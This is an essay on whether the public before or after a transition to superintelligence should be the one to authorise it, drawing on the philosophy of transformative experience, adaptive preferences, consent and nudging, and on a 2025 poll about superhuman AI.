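# Transformative societal choices that change the values of those who judge them

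## How a choice can change the people who judge it

Some collective choices change the values of the people who later judge them. A country that industrialises or converts to a new religion may raise grandchildren who care about different things than the generation that chose, and who approve of the change by standards it gave them. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in individual lives, especially in the decision to have a first child, and a few have applied it to politics. It now matters in practice for AI policy because several companies intend to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In this report, a transition is any collective change large enough to alter what people value, including the building and spread of superintelligence. The earlier public decides before a transition, and the later public lives after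 it. Some people belong to both, while others die too early or are born too late.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The buy-in has to come before anyone lifts the prohibition, but the statement doesn't specify whether the public means Americans, the citizens of every country that would feel the effects, or everyone alive. It also doesn't specify when the public should be asked, which could affect the answer. The statement permits AI that falls short of superintelligence, so the public may spend another ten years living with ever stronger systems. By then its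 values may differ from those of the public that knew chatbots in 2025, perhaps partly because of living with those systems.

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent of 2,000 US adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which contains the full results, states that respondents were interviewed by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The results were weighted to match the national population and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of systems that "significantly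 exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples, and a note that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The possible answers included never, only after confirming control and safety, through normal business processes, and as quickly as possible.

Those answers make both headline figures harder to interpret. The 64 per cent includes the 30 per cent of respondents who chose "never", which leaves about 34 per cent whose answer resembles the statement's own safety condition. The institute equates the 5 per cent with support for the status quo, but that figure leaves out about 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes, arguably a better description of how companies develop AI now. A further 16 per cent gave answers that Bryson Gillette classes as ambiguous. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers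 and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone outside the 5 per cent, including the undecided.

In the same poll, 61 per cent of respondents called "Transformation of human society and values" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. This was the lowest figure for the six risks listed; extinction and loss of control each drew 66 per cent. Fifty-three per cent called "Expanding human capabilities and consciousness" a good reason to develop it. At least 14 per cent of the sample must therefore have given both answers, treating changes to human beings as a reason both for and against development.

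Support for unrestricted AI development may also depend on who is asked and when. It was 39 per cent among people who use AI tools daily and 52 per cent among people who work in AI and machine learning. Bryson Gillette lists both among the groups most favourable to it. Using the technology may change people's minds, or enthusiasts may be the first to take it up, and a survey taken once can't separate the two explanations. If use does change minds, "strong public buy-in" could arrive without anyone having answered the objections people raised in 2025.

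### What an experience teaches and what it changes

The standard analysis of such choices comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine a one-time offer to become a vampire. A painless bite would give the reader immortality, great strength and new senses, but the reader would have to drink animal blood and avoid sunlight. All the reader's friends have accepted. They say they love it and their lives have a new purpose, but they can't explain it to a human. Paul (2019) returns to the case and asks whether anyone should make an irreversible decision on such evidence.

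A vampire's bite teaches a person what being a vampire is like, which she could not have learned in any other way. Paul calls this an epistemic transformation. The bite also changes her core preferences and values, which is a personal transformation. One kind of transformation can happen without the other. Paul's low-stakes example is the durian, a Southeast Asian fruit whose taste no description conveys. Trying it for the first time teaches the eater something new but does not otherwise change her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* classes a first taste of vegemite the same way, and reserves the term "transformative experience" for cases that combine both kinds of change.

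Each kind makes its own trouble for rational choice. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out the procedure that Paul takes as her standard. A person lists the possible outcomes of an option, gives each a value v and a probability p, and adds up the products:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

She does the same for every other option and picks the one with the highest total. If she can't imagine an outcome, she has no v to enter and can't start the calculation, though how much people can foresee is disputed. A personal transformation creates the opposite problem, because the same outcome may have one v under her present preferences and another under the preferences she will have once she is living in it. The formula doesn't specify which to use. As Villiger notes, she has to decide whether to base her choice on past, present or transformed preferences.

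Parenthood is Paul's main real-life example, and it shows why solving the first difficulty would not solve the second. First-time parents become attached to a particular person who does not exist when they decide to have a child, so they can't know beforehand what that attachment will be like. In a talk for the website Edge, however, Paul imagines a case in which the evidence is ideal. A child-free woman loves her life and has no desire for children. All the research indicates, and all her friends agree, that once she becomes a parent she will value parenthood far more than the life she has now, but at present she gives it a low value. If she follows the evidence and maximises value, she must, in Paul's words, "give up your present self and replace it with your future self". Paul describes the result as a kind of self-alienation.

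Suppose voters learned from a perfect forecast that their descendants would adore life with superintelligence. They would then know as much about the outcome as the formula requires, but they would still have to decide whether that adoration is a reason to go ahead. Some might find it the most alarming part of the forecast.

### The fox and the grapes

People may also come to approve of a choice because they have adjusted their wants to the options it left them. The social theorist Jon Elster built his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* around the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that formed because it fits the available options. Elster aimed the example at theories that judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a theory implies that the fox loses nothing by being fenced out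 of the vineyard, since it no longer wants grapes, even though it stopped wanting them only because it could not get them. Elster distinguished this process from other ways of coming to want what one has, but the basic worry does not depend on those distinctions.

In Paul's cases, such as becoming a vampire, an experience changes the person and gives her knowledge she lacked, and she may well have more options than before. In Elster's case, the fox's preference changes because he can't reach the grapes, and he learns nothing about how they taste. Paul's puzzle arises for the person who has yet to choose, while Elster's arises for anyone who must decide afterwards how much weight to give to people who say they are content. Calling values "transformed" also leaves open whether they are better or worse than the old ones, whereas calling a preference adaptive usually raises a doubt about it.

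In practice, it is hard to tell whether a choice has given people new knowledge or changed their core values. Paul's vampires can't become human again, and they say they wouldn't even if they could. They may be content because of what they now know, because their core values have changed, or because there is no way back, and they would say the same thing in each case. The same would be true of a later public after an irreversible transition, so a survey that found people satisfied would not show why.

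The same suspicion applies to the earlier public, whose values are also shaped partly by its lack of options. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 22 per cent called "Ending disease, aging, and death" a bad reason to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably have considered views about mortality or about the downsides of escaping it. Others may have made their peace with death because no human being has ever been able to avoid it.

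### From one person to a public

Peter Allen, a political scientist at the University of Bath, brought Paul's idea of transformative experience into political theory. In *Transformative experiences in political life* (2017), he argues that such experiences are common enough in and around politics to change how people think about the role of certainty there. *Choosing uncertainty*, his short summary of the argument, begins with individuals. A first-time candidate can picture the travel and the meetings with voters, but not what it feels like to vote on matters of life and death. Her views on policy may also shift on the way to office. A voter from a family that has always backed Labour may find that voting for another party unsettles her sense of who she is.

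Allen then borrows the philosopher Eric Schliesser's term "collective transformative experiences" for cases in which voters face a transformative choice as a group. His example is the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. The choice was epistemically transformative because voters had little idea what leaving would involve until the country went through it. Allen also describes the change in the United Kingdom's identity in relation to the rest of the world as "something akin to" a personal transformation. He adds that individual policymakers can also bring about collective cases, as when people who set climate policy make transformative decisions for their citizens and themselves.

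The epistemic half of the Brexit example seems sound. The other half is weaker, and Allen is right to hedge it. A country's standing in the world can change while its citizens still want what they wanted before, and Leave and Remain voters may both have kept their core values throughout. The problem of whose values count arises only when a transition changes the people who judge it.

Such change may also happen without a single moment like the bite. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences arise gradually and cumulatively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, where no one coffee or dinner transforms anybody, but after decades the relationship has changed a person in ways she could not have imagined beforehand. Industrialisation changed people gradually like this, and the spread of AI might too.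 If so, there may be no day on which a pollster could survey the public while it is still deciding and before its values have begun to change.

A public differs from a person in other ways that matter for every answer to the problem. In Paul's story, one individual takes the bite and later judges it, and we can at least ask whether she is still the same self. A public's values are a summary of what many people want, so they can change even if nobody changes their mind, because sceptics die and children who never shared their doubts grow up. The earlier public was also divided. In the autumn of 2025, some people wanted superhuman AI soon, some later and some never, while the wishes of others were unclear.

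A minority may also refuse. Paul advises people to choose by whether they want to discover who they will become. Allen applies this advice to politics, where he thinks it could free people from the demand to be certain and draw more of them into public life. But a majority that follows the advice decides for everyone else too. In the vampire story, a person can refuse and stay human while her friends become vampires, but someone who refuses superintelligence would probably still live under institutions and in an economy that depend on it. Some refusers may keep their old values through the transition and go on objecting. An average of later public opinion would then mix the judgments of people whose values changed with those of people whose values did not.

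Finally, some members of the later public are not yet born when the earlier public decides. A child born after the transition has no earlier values to lose, so the idea of personal transformation does not apply to her. She cannot compare the two worlds from memory, and she could not have given prior consent, which is permission given before an act by the people it will affect. The broader term "endogenous preference", from economics and law, does cover her liking for the world she grew up in. It means a preference that the policy or institution being assessed helped to produce.

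### An example with numbers

A small example separates the central problem from these complications. Suppose that each public can rate life without the transition and life with it on the same scale from 0 to 100, and that a public that declines the transition keeps its values.

| | Life without the transition | Life with the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier public | 60 | 40 |
| Later public | 20 | 80 |

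If the earlier public declines the transition, it continues to judge by the first row and approves, because it gets 60 where it could have had 40. If the transition goes ahead, the people who look back on it judge by the second row and also approve, because they have 80 where they could have had 20. This is a happy-either-way case, a choice after which people would approve of whichever option they had taken. Paul's child-free woman faces such a choice, since she is glad of her life now and would later be glad of life as a parent if she had a child.

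Approval after the event is thus certain whatever happens, so it can't show which choice was better. The earlier public prefers 60 to 40 and will refuse prior consent, but anyone who goes ahead regardless will easily get ratification, which is approval given after the act and meant to authorise it. The 2025 poll is evidence about the first row at most, and it is rough evidence because about a third of the sample objected only for as long as safety remains unproven. Nobody has data for the second row.

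The common scale is a large assumption. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, likens choosing for one's future selves to dividing resources between different people, since both require comparing values between minds that have no access to each other. Much of the example holds without the scale. Each public's approval of its own situation depends only on which of the two numbers in its row is larger, and changing the units does not affect that. The earlier public prefers its situation by 20 points and the later public by 60, but the later preference is three times as strong only if both are measured on the same scale.

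If the numbers in each row are reversed, the earlier public rates life without the transition at 40 and life with it at 60, while the later public rates life without it at 80 and life with it at 20. This is an unhappy-either-way case, in which each public prefers the situation it is not in. It could happen if people longed for an end to work and scarcity but, once they had it, missed the efforts that used to structure their days. The earlier public would consent to the transition, and the later public would refuse to ratify it. If the transition were reversible and values reverted along with it, such a public would switch back and forth forever, each time correcting what looked like a mistake. The public in the first example would stay in whichever situation it was in, because it would prefer that one.

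Some transitions produce no such conflict. If the later public rated life with the transition at 30 and life without it at 70, both publics would prefer to do without it, so it would not matter whose values counted. One has to choose between judges only when the change of values reverses the ranking, and there are five answers to how the decision should be made. The first is to let the earlier public decide, on the ground that only people who can still refuse are able to consent. The second is to let the later public decide, because they know what the result is like and have to live with it. The third is to weigh both publics' values, which requires the common scale and a rule for how much each side counts. The fourth is to consider how the values changed, so that the later public's 80 might count in full if it grew out of experience and reflection, and for much less if it came from manipulation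 or from the lack of any way back. The fifth is that neither public's approval should decide, because whether the transition is right depends on a standard that does not change when people's values do.

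## The view that only the public before the change can consent

The case for the earlier public starts from the point that consent is permission, and permission has to exist when someone acts on it. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking him has wronged him, even if the operation goes well and he thanks her afterwards. His thanks may mean that he forgives her or won't sue, but he can't give her permission after the fact. Doctors do treat unconscious patients without asking, but they go by what the patient would probably say if he could speak, and they lose that excuse when he is awake and refusing.

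Approval after the event therefore comes too late to be consent. It might still be good evidence that the act was right, but not always. Suppose a man secretly gives a woman a drug that makes her sincerely glad he did so. She would have been just as glad whatever else the drug had done to her, so her gladness is no evidence that it did her any good. If her gladness counted as permission, anyone with such a drug could do what he liked to anybody, and only people who couldn't change minds afterwards would have a duty to ask first. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has made a related point about individual choices, that expecting to be glad of a choice is often a poor reason for making it.

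A company that builds superintelligence might end up with more influence over what people value than any government or church has had. Even if the company never intended to use that influence, the public's later approval could be a product of what it did. If such approval could authorise the transition to superintelligence, the companies most able to change people's values would have the least need to ask for their consent beforehand. Only the public before the transition can refuse while refusal still makes a difference. On this view, only that public can authorise the transition, judging by the values it has now.

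Few real transitions would closely resemble the drug. People also learn things during a transition, and a later public that approves because its children no longer die of leukaemia differs from the woman with the drink. The drug argument discredits approval only to the extent that people would have approved whatever the transition had done to them. Where approval rests on real benefits, defenders of the view can object only that it came too late to count as consent, as with the patient whose operation went well. The change was still made without consent, though the wrong looks smaller.

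### Reasons to keep what exists

An earlier public might refuse because it expects life with superintelligence to be worse. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers a reason to refuse even an improvement. He defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value would replace them.

In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate the idea with a sculpture. Michelangelo carves his David from an extremely rare material, then realises he could have made an even more beautiful Eve from it. He could still destroy the David and carve the Eve, and everyone agrees that he would succeed. On Cohen's view he should leave the David alone, because anyone willing to make the swap cares about the amount of beauty in the world and not about the statue. The swap ignores what Cohen calls the statue's particular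 value. Cohen also recognises personal value, which a thing has through its relation to someone, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one.

Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. He wrote that he wouldn't want genetic manipulation to eliminate all our bad features, because they are part of what makes people the creatures we cherish. He wanted to preserve human beings as they are, partly because they have a certain form of value and partly because "they are us".

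By this reasoning, a public that rates present life at 60 and life after a transition at 65 could decline the transition without making a mistake. If the gap were large enough, it would have to accept, because Cohen allows that a big enough gain can outweigh the bias, though he doesn't say how big. He also holds that justice always outweighs it. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths.

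The bias also permits considerable change. All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, could install electricity and remain what it was, but a glass tower in the main quad would compromise it. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if, like the wiring, it doesn't rupture people's sense of heritage. They think Cohen's argument gives the most reason to be wary of changes that are both radical and immediate, and a quick transition to superintelligence would be both.

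Even philosophers who sympathise with Cohen have found gaps in his reasoning. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, builds on Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter who cares about making particular paintings, not about the total amount of beauty. She might destroy one of her works to make a new one that she knows will be worse. So caring about particular things is not in itself a reason to favour those that already exist. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) adds that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable, which may make the David worth more than the Eve.

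A more serious difficulty is that Cohen's bias favours whatever exists at the time. As Quigley notes, Cohen accepted that his position supports keeping a newly made thing over restoring the one it replaced. The bias therefore supports the old way of life before a transition and the new one afterwards, as in the happy-either-way case. Quigley instead bases the bias on psychological attachment, which fades slowly after its object is gone. On that account, people who remembered the old world would have some reason to bring it back, but their grandchildren would not. Cohen's argument can't establish that the decision belongs to the earlier public, though it makes that public's refusal more reasonable if it does.

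### Whether the refusal is only status quo bias

People often prefer an option merely because they already have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

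An earlier public that refuses a transition may also be showing status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect. If someone thinks that raising some quantity, such as the human lifespan, would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes that the present level is better than any level near it, and she has to explain why. Most levels of a quantity are not local optima, so it would be surprising if the present one happened to be. If she can't explain it, she has reason to suspect herself of status quo bias.

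The US President's Council on Bioethics took this position when it published its doubts about much longer lives and then said it would not favour shorter ones either. Some of the 22 per cent in the Bryson Gillette poll who called ending disease, ageing and death a bad reason to build superhuman AI may hold it too. Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible justifications: evolution may already have tuned the quantity, the change may be too burdensome to make, it may be too risky, or it may not benefit anyone who exists now. Anyone who would like less AI than there is today passes the test, and can oppose more of it without being suspected of status quo bias.

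In a stronger version, the double reversal test, a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and makes people slightly less intelligent, so they take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent that. Leaving the water alone has the same result as taking the therapy when there is no poison, so anyone who would leave it alone has a strong reason to favour the therapy even without the poison. Their choice to leave it alone already takes account of costs and risks.

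Both versions assume that the judge's standard stays fixed while the quantity changes. But the quantity may itself be a value, such as how much people care about independence compared with comfort. Someone who thinks her own balance is right will think it worse if people cared either less or more about independence, because she is judging by the values she has. The later public would get the same result with its own balance, so the test can't show that either public is biased. Bostrom and Ord would object that a judge in ethics should judge soundly, not just report her preferences. That is fair, but it assumes a standard independent of both publics' values, which the test doesn't supply.

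The double reversal test still works for changes of value that people would welcome by the values they had before the change. Suppose a pollutant makes people less kind and a therapy exactly offsets it. When the pollutant is about to clear, people whose values have not yet changed can ask whether they would put it back. If they wouldn't, they want to be kinder than they are, and their answer counts. If the therapy also made them pleased with the therapy, their answer would count no more than the drugged woman's gladness.

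Bostrom and Ord concede that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise. Bostrom and Ord also consider only consequences and leave open whether there are moral limits on how anyone may bring them about. Consent is such a limit. A patient who refuses an operation merely because he prefers what he is used to has still refused. Proof of bias would give supporters of a transition a good argument to put to the earlier public, but no right to go ahead if the public still said no.

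### Values that earlier changes made

One objection to this view is that unauthorised changes also produced the earlier public's values. If approval that comes from such a change has no authority, then the earlier public's refusal has none either. Nobody asked the public of 1900, for example, to approve the values of 2025. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, the economist Robin Hanson lists changes he has seen in his own life, including great declines in religion, patriotism and militarism, more parental attention to children and far more acceptance of homosexuality. He thinks no one was in charge of picking these changes or evaluating them afterwards. People guard their own deep values, because once those change they won't want them back, yet communities freely copy new values from whoever has prestige.

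A defender can reply that people may refuse something even if outside influences shaped their values. A woman raised in a strict sect may turn down a drug for reasons the sect gave her, and it is still wrong to slip it into her drink. The drugged woman's gladness didn't count as permission because the man had produced it by the act he needed permission for. The public of 2025 got its values from churches, markets, television and much else, but not from superintelligence. By the same reasoning, a later public has full authority over what happens next, including whether to go back, but it can't retroactively give permission for what has already happened.

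This reply is weaker when the transition is gradual. If superintelligence arrives by small steps over twenty years, each year's public comes before some changes and after others. Opinion might shift from refusal to approval along the way, and a company that waited until then to ask would get consent from people whom the earlier steps had already changed. The defender could demand consent to the whole course at the start, but hardly anyone would know what that course was. Whether a public can know enough to consent is a separate problem.

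Hanson is divided on whether to resist such changes. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he regrets that society has restrained nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and calls for freeing artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he worries that cultures are drifting towards values that don't work. He asks whether a person whose culture has changed should go along outwardly while keeping her old values, abandon both the old values and the new, or trust that the elites had good reasons for the new ones, but he doesn't decide.

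In *You Are Not Your Values*, Hanson compares values to clothes, which people take off when they find a big stain. He argues that people might look for better values if they became convinced that the process that gave them their current ones was broken. A commenter replied that a person can criticise a value only by appeal to another value she holds. That seems right, and it supports the earlier public's claim to consent. When that public revises its values for reasons it can already appreciate, the revision is its own, and it can consent by the revised values. Hanson's argument gives it good reason to examine its values before deciding, but not to defer to a later public whose values may have drifted.

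The two publics might also disagree less than Hanson expects. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange in which a participant called Katja suggests that instrumental values have changed a lot but core ones, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. Hanson answers that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with people today.

### Refusals that look wrong in hindsight

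In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, and in 1971 they voted in favour by about the same margin. Few people would now defend the 1959 result, but a rule that makes an earlier public's refusal binding seems to justify it.

One reply is that the men who voted in 1959 were only half of the adults affected, so a view that requires the consent of those affected can hardly endorse the ballot. But some women also opposed women's suffrage, and an electorate of both sexes might conceivably have voted no. A better reply is that women needed nobody's permission to vote. An act needs consent when it would otherwise wrong someone, as surgery would, but letting women vote wrongs nobody and ends the wrong of excluding them. The same holds for abolishing slavery.

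That reply makes the view depend on an account of rights that consent can't provide. Supporters of superintelligence could then argue that people with diseases that only superintelligence would cure have a right to the cure, and that a majority's refusal has no more authority over them than the Swiss men's refusal had over women. The defender would have to answer that no one has a right to a cure whose development puts everyone else's lives and values at risk.

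People today may approve of women's suffrage partly because they grew up with women voting and find it natural. Their approval still survives the drug objection, because the arguments for suffrage were already available in 1959, when about a third of the men who voted accepted them. The reformers also did as the view recommends, since after losing they kept arguing for twelve years and asked again, though women had no federal vote in the meantime.

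### What a majority may permit

Suppose everyone rates present life at 40, while three quarters of the public rate life with the transition at 75 and the other quarter rate it at 15. The average for life with the transition is 60, so the public as a whole prefers it. The majority can consent to what will happen to them, but it is hard to see how they could consent for the minority, since one patient can't consent to another's surgery.

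Majorities bind minorities over taxes and roads. A common justification is that the losers keep their opinions and their votes and may win next time. This justification fails for a transition that changes the dissenters' values, because the people who would have voted to reverse it may no longer want to. But majorities already change dissenters' values through schools and broadcasting, and a flat rule against doing so would forbid compulsory education. Courts have sometimes made exceptions to compulsory education. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents keep their children out of school after the eighth grade, largely because high school threatened the Amish way of life. The exemption was workable because the Amish could live somewhat apart, but people who refuse superintelligence may have nowhere to do that.

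If a majority may not consent for dissenters, one option is to require unanimity. In the 2025 poll, 30 per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so this requirement would rule the technology out for the foreseeable future. Those who want it would object that a veto imposes on them too, though it denies them something they want without changing what they want. Another option is for the majority to go ahead only if the rest have a real way to live without the technology, which would mean limiting how far AI reshapes the shared economy. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "strong public buy-in", which suggests more than a bare majority but less than everyone. That may be a sensible political standard, but it is weaker than the consent a surgeon needs, and the view drew its moral force from the comparison with surgery.

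### The 60/40 and 80/20 example

In the original example, the earlier public prefers life without the transition by 60 to 40. It refuses, so on this view nobody may go ahead. The refusal stands despite the later public's 80, because people would hold the later values only if somebody had gone ahead without permission. By refusing, the public gives up a life it would have come to love, but no one would miss that life because the public would keep its present values.

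The unhappy-either-way case, in which the earlier public consents and the later public wishes it had not, is harder for the view. People born since then can complain that nobody asked them, though those who consented cannot, even if they may regret it. A defender can answer that prior consent is necessary but not sufficient, and that the earlier public also owes something to people it cannot ask. That answer gives some weight to how the later public will judge its own life.

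## The view that the people who live with the result should judge

Most adults who could vote on superintelligence today will be dead by 2100, while people born after the transition may live with its results for centuries and will benefit or suffer depending on how it goes. Those who think the later public should judge find it odd to decide whether these people's lives are good by the tastes of others who died before they were born.

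The later public also knows from experience what life with the transition is like, which the earlier public can't. In the example with numbers, the earlier public's rating of 40 for that life is a guess, whereas the later public's 80 comes from living it. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for trusting people with such experience in *Utilitarianism*, published in 1861. He held that some pleasures are better than others in kind, and that we find out which by asking people who have known both. If nearly all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the better pleasure. Where they disagree, the majority decides. Mill treated their judgment as final because nobody else can compare the two.

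In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin looked for cases in which someone may override another person's wishes for that person's own good, and one of his models was the parent. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, quotes him describing parental control as a wager that the children will later recognise its wisdom. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent", meaning that the parent goes by what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now. A mother who makes her son practise the piano is betting that he will be glad of it at twenty. Dworkin meant the idea to limit parents' authority as well as justify it, since a restriction that no child would ever come to welcome fails the test.

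The comparison suits people not yet born. They can't consent, so somebody has to choose for them, and it seems more respectful to choose by what they will welcome than by what the chooser likes. It suits the adults of the earlier public much less, because they can speak for themselves. Mill would probably have objected to anyone using his judges to overrule them. Dworkin's essay opens with Mill's claim that no number of people may stop an adult from doing as he chooses with his own life for his own benefit. On that principle, someone who has tried both poetry and skittles might know that poetry is better and still have no right to make skittles players read it. Dworkin does allow some paternalism towards adults, largely for decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Building superintelligence may be one of those, so his argument could support stopping a public that wanted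 to go ahead.

*The Duty Against Paternalism* goes further than Dworkin in defending this view. It argues that people may intervene in someone's life only with that person's consent, but that the consent can come after the intervention. If that is right, the surgeon who operates without asking may still get the patient's permission afterwards. She would be betting that he will consent, as Dworkin's parents bet on their child's later approval. But if the operation itself made him consent, as the drug made the woman glad, his consent would be guaranteed.

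Someone also has to predict what the later public will think, because it can't be asked before it exists. A company that expects to profit from the transition has a reason to predict approval.

### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the view a form that officials can use. Their 2008 book *Nudge* defended "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without taking any options away, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. They required that a nudge make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication. His doctor texts him reminders, and he takes the medication and is very glad of the messages.

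The test is stricter than a satisfaction survey. As Pettigrew (2022) explains it in *Nudging for changing selves*, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards in an idealised situation. She would have all the evidence, as much time as she needed and unlimited ability to work out what the evidence implies, and she would be free of temptation, status quo bias and other irrational ways of thinking. The test doesn't require anyone to ask her, and nobody could create these conditions.

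The conditions address some worries about a later public. Its approval of superintelligence wouldn't meet them if it approved because propaganda had misled it, or merely because it had got used to the new world. But someone has to decide which ways of thinking are irrational. Pettigrew considers a worker who cares very little about his retired self and pays £140 a month into a pension, until the government nudges him into paying £200. If caring so little is irrational, the idealised worker no longer thinks that way and welcomes the nudge, but if it is reasonable, he may well object. Pettigrew thinks officials should nearly always go by the person's own account of rationality, but he notes that a choice might change that account.

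The wording of the question matters too. Pettigrew points out that some people want to make their own mistakes. They may be glad of what they chose and still resent the nudge, so the test should ask whether they are glad somebody nudged them. Howard makes a similar distinction using the example of a father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money without thinking that the father was right to gamble. A later public could likewise enjoy life with superintelligence and still think that the people who built it had been reckless. Pollsters would miss that judgment if they asked only whether people were happy with their lives.

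### The contented man who becomes a father

Pettigrew's main case against the test, which he calls Happy Parent, concerns a man in much the same position as Paul's child-free woman. He prefers life without children, but he has talked to enough parents to know that adopting a child would reverse his preference. Pettigrew supposes that, by the man's present values, life without a child is worth 12 and life as a parent 8. By the values he would have after adopting, life without a child is worth 4 and life as a parent 128.

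Suppose the government nudges him into adopting, and everything happens as he predicted. He is now very glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the usual defence of nudges is that they help people reach ends they already have, as the text messages helped Luke. This nudge steered the man towards something he did not want and relied on the result to make him want it. Idealising him makes no difference, because he loves his child and isn't confused, misinformed or biased.

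Pettigrew asks what is wrong with such a nudge when the man has not yet decided how much his future self's values should count. He doubts that it violates the man's autonomy, because on one common account people's ends are their own if, on reflection, they endorse both those ends and the way they acquired them, as the father does. He thinks a better explanation is that a government allowed to do this can shape its citizens' ends, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same may apply to any actor with very great power over people's lives. That could include an AI company whose systems most people consult every day. However, he does not think all such nudges are wrong, and his replacement for the test would permit some.

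One repair is to ask people both before and after the nudge. The contented man would object beforehand, so his nudge would fail the test. The repair no longer treats the people who live with the result as the only judges, and Pettigrew thinks it still goes wrong. In another of his cases, Unhappy Parent, a man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, he would value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge to adopt passes the test, but it moves him from a life he values at 120 to one he would value at 12. He would do better to stay childless and slightly regret it.

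A defender might say that a change of preference is often harmless. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Few people would object to those warnings, even though Jonathan did not want to stop and the nudge produced his approval. But phoning while driving was already dangerous before the warnings, whereas the father's gladness depends on his love for a child he had not yet met.

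### When being glad later is a reason

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why that difference matters. One evening she has to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. This reasoning is good because working is the better choice, which is why she will be glad she did it.

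Harman compares this with a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and never wish she had waited. Her later preference for having had the child would be reasonable, but she should still wait until she is older. Her gladness would come from loving a particular child, and she would feel it even if waiting would have been much better for her.

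Harman says the mistake is to assume that people ought to prefer something now if they will reasonably prefer it later and be in no worse a position to judge. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If someone knows that better evidence will convince her tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, she should believe it today, because the bridge's safety does not depend on when she considers it. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom a person loves, and that changes. So the mother can be right to be glad at thirty, even though she would have been wrong at fourteen to treat that future gladness as a reason for her choice.

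A transition would create a huge number of such attachments. Any large upheaval changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive owes their existence to it. Many people alive today would not exist without the Second World War. Their parents can be glad that events led to their children's births, but it doesn't follow that anyone should have started the war. The idealising conditions could not remove this gladness, because it doesn't rest on an error.

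Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was right. It is not good evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A narrower defence of the later public's judgment therefore seems right. Its approval is good evidence when it rests on benefits the earlier public would also recognise, such as the cure for leukaemia, but much poorer evidence if people are glad of superintelligence because they can't imagine being the people who lived without it.

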